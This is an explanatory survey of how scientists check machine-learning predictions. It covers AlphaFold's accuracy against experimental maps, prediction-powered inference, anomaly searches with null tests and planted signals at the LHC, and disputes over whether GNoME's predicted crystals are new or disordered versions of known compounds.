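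The correction did not carry over well to other proteins. When Sagadinov and colleagues fitted the curves on a general collection of complexes and applied them to 304 from the AlphaFold database, the calibration error at a middle cut-off (0.49) was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 of the uncorrected scores. At the strictest cut-off, however, the correction reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.08. Refitting the curves on about 30 complexes from the new collection gave a lower error than the uncorrected scores at all three cut-offs. Someone working on an unusual family of complexes would therefore need a few dozen measured examples from that family before treating ipTM as a probability.

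### AlphaFold against experimental maps

X-ray crystallographers first obtain a map of where the electrons are, then fit a model of the protein into it. Most tests of AlphaFold use the fitted model as the ground truth, although it can contain mistakes. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested AlphaFold against the maps instead. They computed 102 maps without using the published models. They did use AlphaFold predictions to help compute the maps, which if anything should have favoured AlphaFold.

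The published models matched the maps much better than the AlphaFold predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Some of the difference came from slight bending of the whole structure or shifted domains, and correcting for this raised the predictions' average to 0.67. Terwilliger and colleagues also compared each residue's predicted position with the published one. For comparison, they used pairs of structures of the same protein from different crystal forms.

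| Residues compared | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

The score clearly separates accurately predicted residues from inaccurate ones, but one in ten of the residues with the highest scores is well out of place, twice the rate found between crystal forms of the same protein. pLDDT may still be well calibrated. DeepMind had found it to be an unbiased estimate of lDDT, which depends on the distances between neighbouring residues. A slight bend in the protein barely changes those distances but can move distant residues by several ångströms.

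AlphaFold also made confident errors that bending does not explain. In a coral enzyme, it placed six backbone residues where the map showed no such chain, although pLDDT there was above 90. In another protein it pointed several side chains the wrong way, including some that the experimenters had identified as important to the protein's function. Across the whole set, 7% of side chains in residues with pLDDT of 70 or more clearly contradicted the maps, compared with 2% between crystal forms. AlphaFold was no more accurate in the places that biologists care about most, since the rate was also 7% among the 733 residues that the experimenters' papers discussed.

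Some of AlphaFold's failures come from missing information. One of the proteins forms a pair in which each copy swaps a section with the other. Terwilliger and colleagues gave AlphaFold only a single chain, as DeepMind had done for its 200 million predictions, and AlphaFold predicted that the chain would fold up compactly by itself. A drug designer who needs the exact position of a side chain would still have to measure it, but someone comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins could tolerate errors of this size.

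### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Often a scientist wants an overall figure, such as the share of proteins with some property, and does not need to know which individual predictions are wrong. Averaging the predictions is cheap but carries over any bias in the model. Averaging a few measurements avoids the bias but leaves a wide margin of error. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. With *N* predictions and a separate set of *n* verified cases,

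estimate = (average prediction on the *N* cases) + (average of truth − prediction on the *n* verified cases).

The second term measures the model's bias and removes it. For the variance, the two terms' uncertainties add:

variance = (variance of truth − prediction) / *n* + (variance of predictions) / *N*.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression and other quantities.

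Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 30% are yes. On 200 further cases that a laboratory has verified, the model said yes to 32% and the truth was yes for 26%. The corrected estimate is

0.30 + (0.26 − 0.32) = 0.24.

Say the model was wrong on 26 of the 200 cases (13%), with 19 false alarms and 7 misses. The variance of truth − prediction is then 0.13 − 0.06² ≈ 0.126, and the margin is

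1.96 × √(0.126/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.05.

The 200 verified cases alone would give an estimate of 0.26 with a margin of error of 0.06. The laboratory would have to verify about 295 cases to reach a margin of 0.05 without the model.

The method does not require an accurate model, but the verified cases must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and there must be enough of them for the usual normal approximation. The model must also not have been trained on them, because its errors on those cases would then be too small, and so would the correction. AlphaFold's predictions, for example, must be checked against structures outside its training data.

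Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to test whether cells attach chemical modifications more often to the disordered regions of proteins. Earlier researchers had treated AlphaFold's predictions of disorder as measurements, which greatly overstated the association. With the correction, 316 verified residues were enough to establish the association, compared with 799 using measurements alone. The size of the reduction depends on the model's accuracy. In a study of gene activity, the number of measurements needed fell only from 900 to 764.

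A poor model can even widen the margin. In the example above, this would happen if the model were wrong on more than about 19% of cases. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the predictions count. At λ = 0 the method uses only the verified cases, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. The best weight in the example is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 0.25 and a margin of 0.044. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers scientists who have no ready-made model and must train one on the verified cases. It rotates which cases train the model and which measure its errors, and this gives smaller and more stable intervals than a single split.

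Later work on this approach includes *Regression for the Mean* (2025), which deals with very small verified samples, where λ is hard to estimate. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds calibration, and *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses a predicted distribution for each case instead of a single value. Better use of the predictions can narrow the margin of error, but it can't correct for a poorly chosen sample of verified cases.

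### When the verified cases are the easy ones

Suppose half of the 10,000 cases are easy and half are hard, and all 200 verified cases were easy. On the hard half, the model says yes to 28% of cases, but the correct share is 10%. The true share on the easy half is 26%, so the true overall share is (0.26 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.18. The method still gives 0.24 ± 0.05, a range that does not include 0.18. Verifying 2,000 easy cases would shrink the margin to about 0.02 and make the wrong answer look more certain.

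If the sample includes some hard cases, scientists can reweight it so that each kind of case counts as much as it does in the full set. With 180 easy cases and 20 hard ones, each hard case would count nine times as much as an easy one. This removes the bias but roughly doubles the margin of error, to about 0.1, because the 20 hard cases determine half of the estimate. Reweighting cannot help if the sample has no hard cases.

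The study of experimental maps had a sample of this kind. In that sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90 and 2% were below 70, compared with 36% and 42% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. About 13% of the sample's residues were off by more than 2 ångströms. Reweighting the table's error rates to match the mix of scores in the human predictions raises this to roughly 40%. Most of the increase comes from residues scoring below 70, many of which belong to disordered stretches and have no single correct position. Among residues scoring 70 or more, reweighting raises the rate only from about 12% to 15%.

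Even that 15% is right only if a pLDDT of 85 means the same for proteins that crystallise easily as for those that do not. Nobody can check this with crystal structures alone, and weights can correct only for recorded differences. A random sample of proteins would show whether it is true, but crystallographers could not get every protein in the sample to crystallise.

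## False alarms and planted signals: searches for unknown particles

Crystallographers can measure at least some proteins and compare them with AlphaFold's predictions, but physicists searching for unknown particles have no confirmed examples to check against when a program flags something strange in their collision data. In *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, Vami (2026) notes that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring near Geneva in which protons collide, has revealed no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012.

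Physicists test the search procedure with *null tests*, which run it on data that should contain nothing new, and with *planted signals*, which are known effects hidden in the data.

These tests matter most when physicists use machine learning to search for particles that nobody has proposed. Traditionally, physicists take one proposed particle at a time, simulate what it would look like and search for that. Searching without a proposed particle gives them many more ways to be fooled.

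### A few extra collisions

A heavy particle made in a collision decays at once. If it decays into two quarks, each quark turns into a *jet*, a narrow spray of particles that the detector can measure. Physicists use the energies and directions of the two jets to calculate the "dijet mass", the mass of whatever produced them. They give it in GeV or TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV, and a proton weighs about 1 GeV). The number of jet pairs from ordinary collisions falls along a smooth curve as the dijet mass rises. A new particle would add a bump to the curve at its own mass.

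Physicists have found many particles by hunting for bumps, including the Higgs, but a rare particle's bump can drown in the background. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, describe the data as a mixture:

p_data(z) = (1 − λ) p_b(z) + λ p_s(z)

Here *z* stands for the measurements of one collision. Their distribution is p_b in ordinary collisions (the background) and p_s in collisions that contain the new particle (the signal), and λ is the share of collisions that contain it. The search tests whether λ is above zero. Physicists know neither λ nor p_s, and they know p_b only approximately.

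A single collision is almost never enough to show that a new particle exists, because known processes can usually produce one that looks the same. Kasieczka, Nachman, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *The LHC Olympics 2020*, compare the task to noticing a few more elephants than usual at a watering hole, rather than spotting one that flies. Physicists therefore need to know very precisely how many similar collisions to expect from known processes alone.

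### Local and global significance

Physicists measure an excess by its *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there is only background. In *VERaiPHY*, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) stress that this is not the probability that there is only background, which also depends on what fraction of the particles physicists search for are real. By convention, physicists convert the p-value to a number of "sigmas", using the tail of a bell curve. Two sigma corresponds to a p-value of 0.023, three sigma ("evidence") to about 0.0013, and five sigma ("discovery") to about one in 3.5 million.

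A bump hunter looks in many places, and each is another chance for a fluctuation. The *local* p-value covers only the place where the bump appeared. The *global* p-value is the chance of a bump at least that significant anywhere in the search. An excess of 2.9 sigma has a local p-value of about 0.0019. If the physicists searched 50 independent places, the global p-value is

1 − (1 − 0.0019)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.09,

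or only about 1.3 sigma. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. It is one reason for the strict standard for discovery, since a local five sigma would still be about 4.2 sigma after a search of 50 places. In practice the places overlap, so nobody can simply count them, and physicists estimate the global p-value by repeating the search on many simulated datasets.

### Training on two unlabelled mixtures

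To train an ordinary classifier, physicists would need labelled examples of the new particle, which they don't have. "Classification without labels" avoids the need for them:

1. Choose a window of dijet mass where a particle might be, say 3.2 to 3.8 TeV, and take the collisions just outside it (the "sidebands") for comparison.
2. Train a classifier to tell window collisions from sideband collisions, using features other than the dijet mass, such as the mass of each jet and the number of prongs it splits into.
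3. Apply the classifier to collisions that it did not train on, and keep the most window-like few per cent.
4. Look for a bump in the dijet mass of the collisions that remain, then move the window and start again.

Suppose the window holds 10,000 collisions, of which 100 come from a new particle. Half of the signal collisions have two-pronged jets, but only 1% of the background collisions do. The window then has 50 + 99 = 149 two-pronged collisions, while 10,000 sideband collisions have 100. If the background is otherwise the same in both samples, the classifier can separate the two samples only by learning what the signal looks like, even though no collision is labeled as signal.

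The general argument uses the ratio L = p_s / p_b, which is high for collisions that are more typical of signal than of background. If the signal makes up a fraction f₁ of the first sample and f₂ of the second, a perfect classifier ranks collisions by

(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂).

This rises with L whenever f₁ is larger than f₂, so it ranks collisions in the same order as L does, and no classifier can separate signal from background better than L. In the example, f₁ is 0.01, f₂ is 0 and L is 50 for two-pronged collisions, which gives 1.49, the ratio of 149 to 100.

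To see what the selection gains, physicists compute the *significance improvement*: the fraction of signal that it keeps, divided by the square root of the fraction of background that it keeps. For the two-pronged collisions this is

0.5 / √0.01 = 5.

Before the selection, there were 100 extra collisions on a background of 9,900, which fluctuates by about 100, so the excess was about one sigma. Afterwards, there were 50 on a background of 99, or about five sigma. A weaker classifier may not improve the significance at all. For example, one that keeps half of the signal and a quarter of the background multiplies the significance by 0.5 / √0.25 = 1.

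With only 10 signal collisions in the window, the two-pronged count would be about 105 instead of 149, and the classifier could not distinguish the signal from chance. The method therefore gets worse at recognising signals as they get rarer, which is a serious weakness in a search for rare particles.

### How the classifier can make a false bump

The argument depends on the background looking the same inside and outside the window. Often it differs slightly, because many features of jets change with the dijet mass. The classifier can then learn to recognise background collisions in the window. Amram and colleagues warn that such a difference will usually dominate the training, because the signal is so rare.

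Suppose there is no new particle, and the selection keeps 1% of the background outside the window but 1.5% inside it. Of 10,000 collisions inside the window, 150 survive where the physicists expect 100. This is a five-sigma excess, as large as the one from the real particle in the example above.

Physicists can reduce the danger by choosing features that hardly depend on the dijet mass. They can also learn from the sidebands how the features change with mass, and then build an artificial background sample for the window. The classifier then compares real and artificial collisions of the same mass.

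Chance differences between the samples can also produce a false excess. A classifier with no signal to learn will learn random fluctuations, and if physicists applied it to its own training data, they would see an excess. They use cross-validation to prevent this, but Amram and colleagues report recent work showing that it is not quite enough. Physicists still use the same window to shape the selection and to look for an excess, which can amplify fluctuations, so the p-values are only local.

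Other programs look for rare individual collisions. A common type, the autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary jets, and physicists treat the jets it reconstructs badly as anomalous. These programs can distort the mass curve in a different way. They tend to flag collisions with a very high dijet mass because such collisions are rare, even when their jets are ordinary.

### Searching where there should be nothing

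The CMS and ATLAS collaborations, which operate the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, have both run searches of this kind on pairs of jets (CMS Collaboration, 2024, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*; ATLAS Collaboration, 2025, *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*). Both teams first ran their whole procedure on data that should contain no new particle.

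The simplest source of such data is simulation. Physicists often simulate a process in bulk and give each collision a small weight, but here each simulated collision has to count exactly once. A sample of 10,000 collisions with a weight of 0.01 is much less noisy than 100 real ones and would be easier for a classifier to learn from. Counting each collision once uses up simulations quickly, and CMS had only enough to match about a fifth of its real data. Simulations also describe jets imperfectly, so a procedure can pass a test on simulated collisions and still produce false bumps in real data.

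Both teams therefore also ran their searches on a *control region*, a part of the real data where they expected hardly any signal. The jets from a heavy particle tend to leave at similar angles to the beam, while those from ordinary scattering are often further apart, so the teams used widely separated pairs. These pairs come from real collisions and include any quirks of the detector. But their features are not related to one another in quite the same way as in the main data, and there is only one such dataset, so physicists cannot repeat the test many times. An unexpected kind of particle could also turn up in the control region, and flagging it would not be a false alarm.

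ATLAS added a third test, which uses the main data without revealing any signal in them:

1. Pick a small fraction of the collisions at random. This weakens any hidden signal, because significance falls with the square root of the amount of data. (Keeping 1% would turn three sigma into 0.3.)
2. Train a generative model on these collisions, so that it can produce realistic jets for any given dijet mass.
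3. Use it to generate full-sized artificial datasets, with dijet masses taken from the real data, where earlier searches had found no bump.
4. Run the complete search on ten of these datasets.

ATLAS physicists checked the method with a planted signal. They added enough simulated signal to the control region to produce a three-sigma excess, then thinned the data and generated a new dataset from what was left. The search found no excess in the new dataset, so the procedure removes a signal of that size.

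A mass region passed if both the median and the spread of its significances stayed below one sigma in all three kinds of test. Seven of the eight regions passed, and ATLAS left the lowest-mass region, which failed, out of the results. Amram and colleagues say the artificial datasets exposed a significant bias at low masses that the other checks had not fully shown. The ATLAS Collaboration attributes the failure to the relation between the dijet mass and the masses of the two jets, which differs at low masses and makes the background harder to construct. In the remaining regions, the physicists used the artificial datasets to correct their final significances by at most 0.5 sigma.

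The largest excess in the real data was about 1.3 sigma. The lowest region that had passed also showed a deficit of almost three sigma, which did not appear in the test data. The deficit could be chance, since ATLAS tried many combinations of regions, features and selections. But it is next to the region that failed, and a bias that removes collisions could hide a real particle. The correction would not help, because ATLAS allowed it only to reduce excesses.

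Ten datasets are enough to reveal a general shift of more than about 0.3 sigma in one region's significances, but physicists would need millions to show that false five-sigma excesses occur only once in 3.5 million searches. One of ATLAS's two search methods also uses a generative model to construct its background. Amram and colleagues are concerned that artificial data may be easier for such a model to imitate than real data, because the model's output and the artificial data are both a little too smooth. A search could then pass the test more easily than it should.

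### The LHC Olympics

Null tests reveal false alarms, but a method that never reported anything would pass them all. Kasieczka and colleagues organised the LHC Olympics 2020 to test whether new methods could detect a particle, and more than a hundred researchers took part. The organisers released three "black boxes" of a million simulated collisions each, and any box might contain a new particle. Contestants had to say whether each box contained one and, if so, give its mass, the masses of the particles it decayed into and the number of collisions that produced it.

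Contestants practised on a labelled dataset with a 3.5 TeV particle that decayed into two others, of 500 and 100 GeV. The organisers varied the simulation settings from box to box so that the practice background would not quite match the background in the boxes, just as simulations do not quite match real data.

Box 1 contained 834 signal collisions from a particle with a mass of 3.823 TeV. It decayed in the same way as the practice particle, but into particles of 732 and 378 GeV. Four of the nine blind entries gave the right mass, one within its stated error and three within 200 GeV. Only one of the four, which estimated the densities of signal and background directly, also got the other quantities right.

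Four successes out of nine may overstate how well the methods worked. If the contestants had guessed at random between 3 and 6 TeV, each would have had about a 13% chance of coming within 200 GeV, so about one of the nine would have succeeded by luck. One of the four successful entries used a network trained on the practice signal, and its author thought it might not have detected any real signal. Another entry, not among the four, reported a particle of 3.5 TeV decaying into particles of 500 and 100 GeV, which are exactly the masses in its training data.

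The answer key for Box 1 was also incomplete. One of the organisers' settings had accidentally created a bump in the background, and a team that searched by hand reported it. The entry counted as a miss, although the bump was in the data.

Box 2 contained no signal, and Box 3 had a particle of 4.2 TeV. Five methods produced blind results for both:

| Method | Box 2 (no signal) | Box 3 (particle at 4.2 TeV) |
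|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique | 4.8 TeV | A particle decaying partly into invisible ones |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 4.2 TeV | Nothing |
| Clustering | 4.6 TeV | 3.1 TeV |
| QUAK, which uses simulated signals as a rough guide | 5 TeV | 5 to 5.5 TeV |
| Topic model, adapted from text analysis | Nothing | 5.4 to 6.4 TeV |

Four of the five methods reported a particle in Box 2, which had none, and none correctly identified the real one in Box 3. The recurrent autoencoder reported a particle only in Box 2. The topic model was right about whether each box had a particle, but it overestimated the mass of the one in Box 3 by more than 1 TeV. All the false alarms in Box 2 were at high masses, where there are few collisions and a small fluctuation can look like a signal.

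Box 3 was deliberately hard. The particle decayed in two ways, giving 1,200 collisions with two jets and 2,000 with three. The organisers chose these numbers so that neither group alone would produce a significant excess. Many of the jets also had little internal structure to set them apart from background. Kasieczka and colleagues suspect that some methods were too closely tuned to the kind of signal in the practice data and Box 1.

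After the organisers revealed the answers, several more teams reported a particle near the right mass in Box 1, and the team that used the recurrent autoencoder no longer saw anything in Box 2. The methods may have improved, but these results are much weaker evidence because the teams already knew the answers.

### Planted signals in the CMS search

CMS used five methods side by side, including QUAK and Tag N' Train, one of the successful methods from Box 1. The physicists planted simulated particles in simulated background, varied the number of signal collisions and repeated the whole analysis, including the training, each time. For comparison, they ran a plain bump hunt that ignored the internal structure of the jets.

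They planted about 20 kinds of signal, and machine learning helped with some but made the search less sensitive to others. In the best case, a particle whose two jets each had six prongs, the plain search would have needed 6.4 times as much signal as the machine-learning search to reach five sigma. The CMS Collaboration also lists the smallest signal that each search could be expected to rule out. By that measure, the best of the five methods did worse than the plain search on 7 of 22 variants for a particle of 3 TeV, and on 11 of 21 at 5 TeV. These were mostly signals in which only one of the jets was unusual, or in which the prongs were so close together that they looked like one.

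Machine-learning searches are less sensitive than a search for one specific particle. Vami calls the loss "modest", while Amram and colleagues put it at a factor of two or more in general. A physicist with a definite particle in mind should therefore still search for that particle specifically. The machine-learning methods are useful for the many possibilities that nobody has time to search for individually.

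In the real data, the largest excess was 2.9 sigma, at 2.3 TeV. It came from a variant of CATHODE, one of the five methods, that also considered whether jets contained a bottom quark. The original version gave 2.2 sigma at the same mass, but this adds little support because the two versions used nearly the same information. QUAK gave 2.6 sigma at 4.7 TeV, and an autoencoder gave 2.3 sigma at 4.9 TeV. The other two methods found nothing above 1.5 sigma. These figures are all local, meaning they don't correct for the search having tested 43 overlapping masses with several methods, so chance could easily account for them.

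A null result is harder to interpret than usual when a classifier learns from the data, because a classifier trained on data with no signal will be bad at recognising any particular signal. To work out which particles they could rule out, the CMS physicists had to add simulated signals to the real data and retrain the classifiers for each signal at each strength. An earlier ATLAS search needed tens of thousands of neural networks for this, according to Kasieczka and colleagues.

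### Finding the top quark again

Planted signals are simulated, so they test a method only on particles that behave as the simulation predicts. To test a method on real particles, physicists can treat a known particle as if nobody had discovered it. CMS chose the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. A fast-moving top quark produces a single jet with three prongs, one of them from a bottom quark.

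The physicists trained a classifier on real collisions, without labels, in a window of jet mass from 145 to 250 GeV. The selected jets had a clear mass peak near 175 GeV, from top quarks, and another near 80 GeV, from jets that contained only the W boson from a top quark's decay. Top quarks made up less than 1% of the original sample but were the largest part of the selected one. Vami's simple estimate of the significance is more than ten sigma.

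CMS then tried to identify the "unknown" particle. Its physicists scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. The three features that mattered most were the mass of the jet, evidence of a bottom quark and a measure of three-pronged structure. The physicists compared these features in the selected jets and in ordinary ones, and concluded that the excess had a mass of about 173 GeV, a bottom quark and three prongs, which correctly describes the top quark.

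This is good evidence that the central idea works on real data, with all the imperfections of the detector, but it does not fully test the main search. Pairs of top quarks do not make a bump in the dijet mass, so CMS had to change both the training and the final step, which measures the signal. The physicists also knew which particle they were looking for when they chose the test, and the available features were well suited to finding it.

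Physicists can also use known particles to test programs that work during data-taking. The LHC produces about 40 million rounds of collisions per second, and CMS can store only a tiny fraction of them. Two machine-learning programs now help decide, within a few microseconds, which unusual collisions to keep, and in 2024 they selected more than four billion. Vami reports that known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the collisions one of the programs selected, although it had never received a description of them. No similar check can show what both programs missed, because CMS does not record the collisions it rejects.

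### What should follow an excess

If a search found a large excess, physicists would first try to identify it, as CMS did with the top quark. They would check whether its features fit together as a particle's should, or suggest a fault in the detector or in the software that reconstructs the jets. If it looked like a particle, they could then design a search for that specific particle, which should be considerably more sensitive than the first.

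Running the second search on the same data would produce a very small p-value with no clear meaning. The physicists would be looking there only because they had seen an excess, and nobody can calculate how many other searches they might have designed if the fluctuation had been somewhere else. Amram and colleagues recommend using such a search only as a rough check, without reporting its p-value, and doing the real test on separate data. If those data are new, the test is a held-out experiment. While the LHC is still running, physicists can get new data by waiting for more collisions.

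When no more data are coming, they have to set some aside before they start. Amram and colleagues suggest reserving between 20% and 50%. The lower figure assumes that the targeted search is twice as sensitive as the first one. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, the targeted search on 20% would then give

2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89

of the significance that the first search would have had on all the data. The first search, on the other 80%, gives √0.8, which is the same. Reserving half the data makes the confirmation strong enough even if the targeted search is no more sensitive than the first. But the price is high, because an excess that would have been five sigma in the full data would be only about 3.5 sigma in the first search, compared with 4.5 if the physicists had reserved 20%.

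Reserved data protect against chance, but not against a constant detector fault, which would produce the same false bump in both parts of the data. A matching excess in the other detector would be better evidence, but physicists might still hesitate. Kasieczka and colleagues point out that for decades theorists had precisely predicted every new fundamental particle before it was found, and they ask whether physicists would believe in one that nobody had predicted.

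### What a search can miss

Amram and colleagues cite a theorem, published by the statistician Arnold Janssen in 2000, that no statistical test can be good at detecting every possible deviation from the background. Every search method therefore has some deviations that it will almost certainly miss.

One test, the New Physics Learning Machine, has a setting that controls how finely it compares the data with the expected background. A fine setting is best for finding narrow bumps, and a coarse one is best for broad excesses. Combining several settings makes the test's sensitivity more even, but each extra setting adds another chance of a false alarm. Physicists must therefore require a larger excess, which loses some of the sensitivity that the best single setting would have had.

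The blind spots of programs that look for rare collisions depend even on which variables physicists use to describe the data. If squares are equally likely to have sides of any length up to 10 centimetres, large areas are rarer than small ones. Similarly, a collision can be an outlier in one set of variables and ordinary in another. Autoencoders also tend to give complicated jets higher anomaly scores than simple ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets flagged top-quark jets, but one trained on top-quark jets had trouble flagging ordinary jets.

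Planted signals test a search only on the kinds of particles that somebody thought of planting. Physicists who have those signals at hand while developing a method may tune it to them, perhaps without meaning to. Both collaborations chose some of their features because these worked well on their benchmark signals. CMS measured a related effect with QUAK, whose guide to possible particles normally includes the benchmarks. When the physicists removed a signal from the guide, QUAK became about 30% less sensitive to it. A particle that nobody has imagined would be at the same disadvantage as the removed signal, or a greater one.

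Amram and colleagues propose setting some signals aside during development and testing the method on them only once it is final. Ideally, an outsider would choose these signals and not tell the analysts what they were, as in the LHC Olympics. Amram and colleagues concede that this may be hard to arrange inside a large collaboration.

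## Making a material and proving that it is new

Machine learning has predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals that chemists can try to make. But the announcement of a new material may mean that a calculation predicts it to be stable, that a laboratory has made it, or that nobody had made it before. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Several well-known announcements did not distinguish between them, and critics objected mostly to the claim of novelty, arguing that the "new" materials were already known under another description. A *novelty check* tests whether a material is already known in this way, which is surprisingly difficult for crystals.

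### Predicting that a crystal is stable

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and the block that repeats is its unit cell. To predict whether a crystal is stable, researchers compare its energy with the energy of anything else the same atoms could form. They usually compute these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method from quantum mechanics.

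Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom relative to the pure elements. (For comparison, the thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.) Someone proposes a second compound, AB₃. Its atoms could instead form AB and leave the remaining B over. Half of the atoms would then be in AB, so the energy of the mixture would be

0.5 × (−400) + 0.5 × 0 = −200 meV per atom.

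If DFT gives AB₃ an energy of −230, it is 30 meV below the mixture of AB and B and should be stable. At −190, it should eventually decompose into them. The *convex hull* plots the lowest energy that any mixture of known compounds can reach at each composition. Researchers describe a candidate by its distance above or below it.

The result depends on which competing compounds the researchers have considered. If someone later finds AB₂ at −330 meV, three quarters of the atoms in AB₃ could go into AB₂, with the rest left as pure B. That mixture would have an energy of about −248 meV, and AB₃ would no longer count as stable. Databases of such calculations also differ on which compounds are stable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 34 predicted compounds in three large databases. Of the 31 compounds that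 appeared in more than one, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that produces candidate materials partly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates the candidates' energies, DFT calculations check the promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. Fewer than 6% of the structures the network selected were stable according to DFT at first, but more than 80% were after six rounds.

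GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Because many compete with one another, only 381,000 ended up on the new hull. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". But the 80% measures agreement with DFT, and DFT can be wrong about what forms in a furnace. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, argue that a calculation can only propose candidates, and that a material counts as discovered once someone has made it.

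GNoME has some experimental support. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and chemists continued to make crystals after that. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched ones that experimenters had obtained independently. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but it does not give a success rate, because chemists seldom publish failed attempts and nobody knows how many other GNoME structures somebody has tried to make.

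### Atoms that share a site

In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate. Potassium chloride has the same structure, and chemists can make crystals in which sodium and potassium are scattered at random over the same set of positions, or "sites". This random arrangement is called *compositional disorder*, and a crystal that has it is called a solid solution. The ratio of sodium to potassium can vary continuously, so one could list any number of compositions.

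DFT needs a definite atom at every site. To represent a disordered crystal, researchers therefore have to arrange its atoms in some repeating order, which usually makes the unit cell larger or less symmetrical. The ordered version then looks like a different crystal. Because the same atoms can be ordered in many ways, one disordered material can be mistaken for many new compounds.

An ordered version may have the lowest energy at absolute zero, the temperature that the calculations assume. At higher temperatures, entropy favours disorder. If two elements share their sites equally and at random, this lowers the free energy by

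kT ln 2 per shared site,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. If ordering the atoms saves only 20 meV per site, the disordered crystal will form instead. Chemically similar elements gain little from ordering, so they usually mix.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found improbable ordering of elements throughout GNoME's results. They picked ten entries at random from its list of 384,870 stable structures and found a known structure corresponding to each. In one entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are so similar that they almost certainly share sites in the crystal rather than occupying separate ones, and niobium (Nb) probably shares them too. If the three are counted as one element, its ratio to iridium and nitrogen is 16:8:4, or 4:2:1, which matches the known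 compound Zr₄Ir₂N.

Ten entries is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had a known counterpart, all ten would have one less than 5% of the time. But the counterpart was not always the same compound. The match for an entry containing actinium and thallium contained lanthanum and rubidium instead, so some of the ten could be new compounds with known structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of GNoME's structures with that of real crystals. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME, which make up about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in experimental crystals lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of those structures. Artificial ordering would produce this kind of difference. About 11% of GNoME's entries also contain radioactive elements such as actinium and technetium, which limits their practical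 use even if the predictions are correct.

### How much of GNoME is disordered?

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) estimated the extent of the problem in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. They trained a neural network on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally measured inorganic crystals, in which 47% of entries have some form of disorder. The network predicted from a chemical formula alone whether different elements would share sites, and it was right about 90% of the time on held-out entries. It predicted disorder in 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds, compared with 39% to 47% for the Materials Project, an older computational database.

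The 80% comes from a strict setting at which the network flagged just under 5% of ordered crystals in the ICSD as disordered. If that error rate also applied to GNoME, the true share of disordered compounds would be at least 79%. But Jakob and colleagues warn that the error rate may be different, because GNoME's formulas differ considerably from those in the training data. They also tried the network on smaller sets of predictions that chemists had already criticised. It flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten entries. Another project had predicted 23 compounds that chemists already knew in disordered versions, and the network flagged only 16 of them.

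The high share in GNoME has two likely causes. Many of its compounds contain four or more elements, which gives similar elements more opportunities to mix. GNoME's developers also looked for compositions missing from earlier computational databases, which had grown out of the ordered part of the ICSD and so lacked known disordered compounds.

Other analyses support this. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) selects the GNoME structures that its own model rates as possible to make. Of those with four elements, 81% contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. Most of the GNoME compounds with three or more metals include a pair of metals whose atoms differ in size by less than 15%, which makes mixing more likely.

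*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports an automated search that matched only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures to known disordered versions. The paper describes this as a lower bound, because the search can find only disordered crystals in its reference data, and manual inspection found plausible matches for many more structures. The low match rate is therefore weak evidence that the remaining structures are new.

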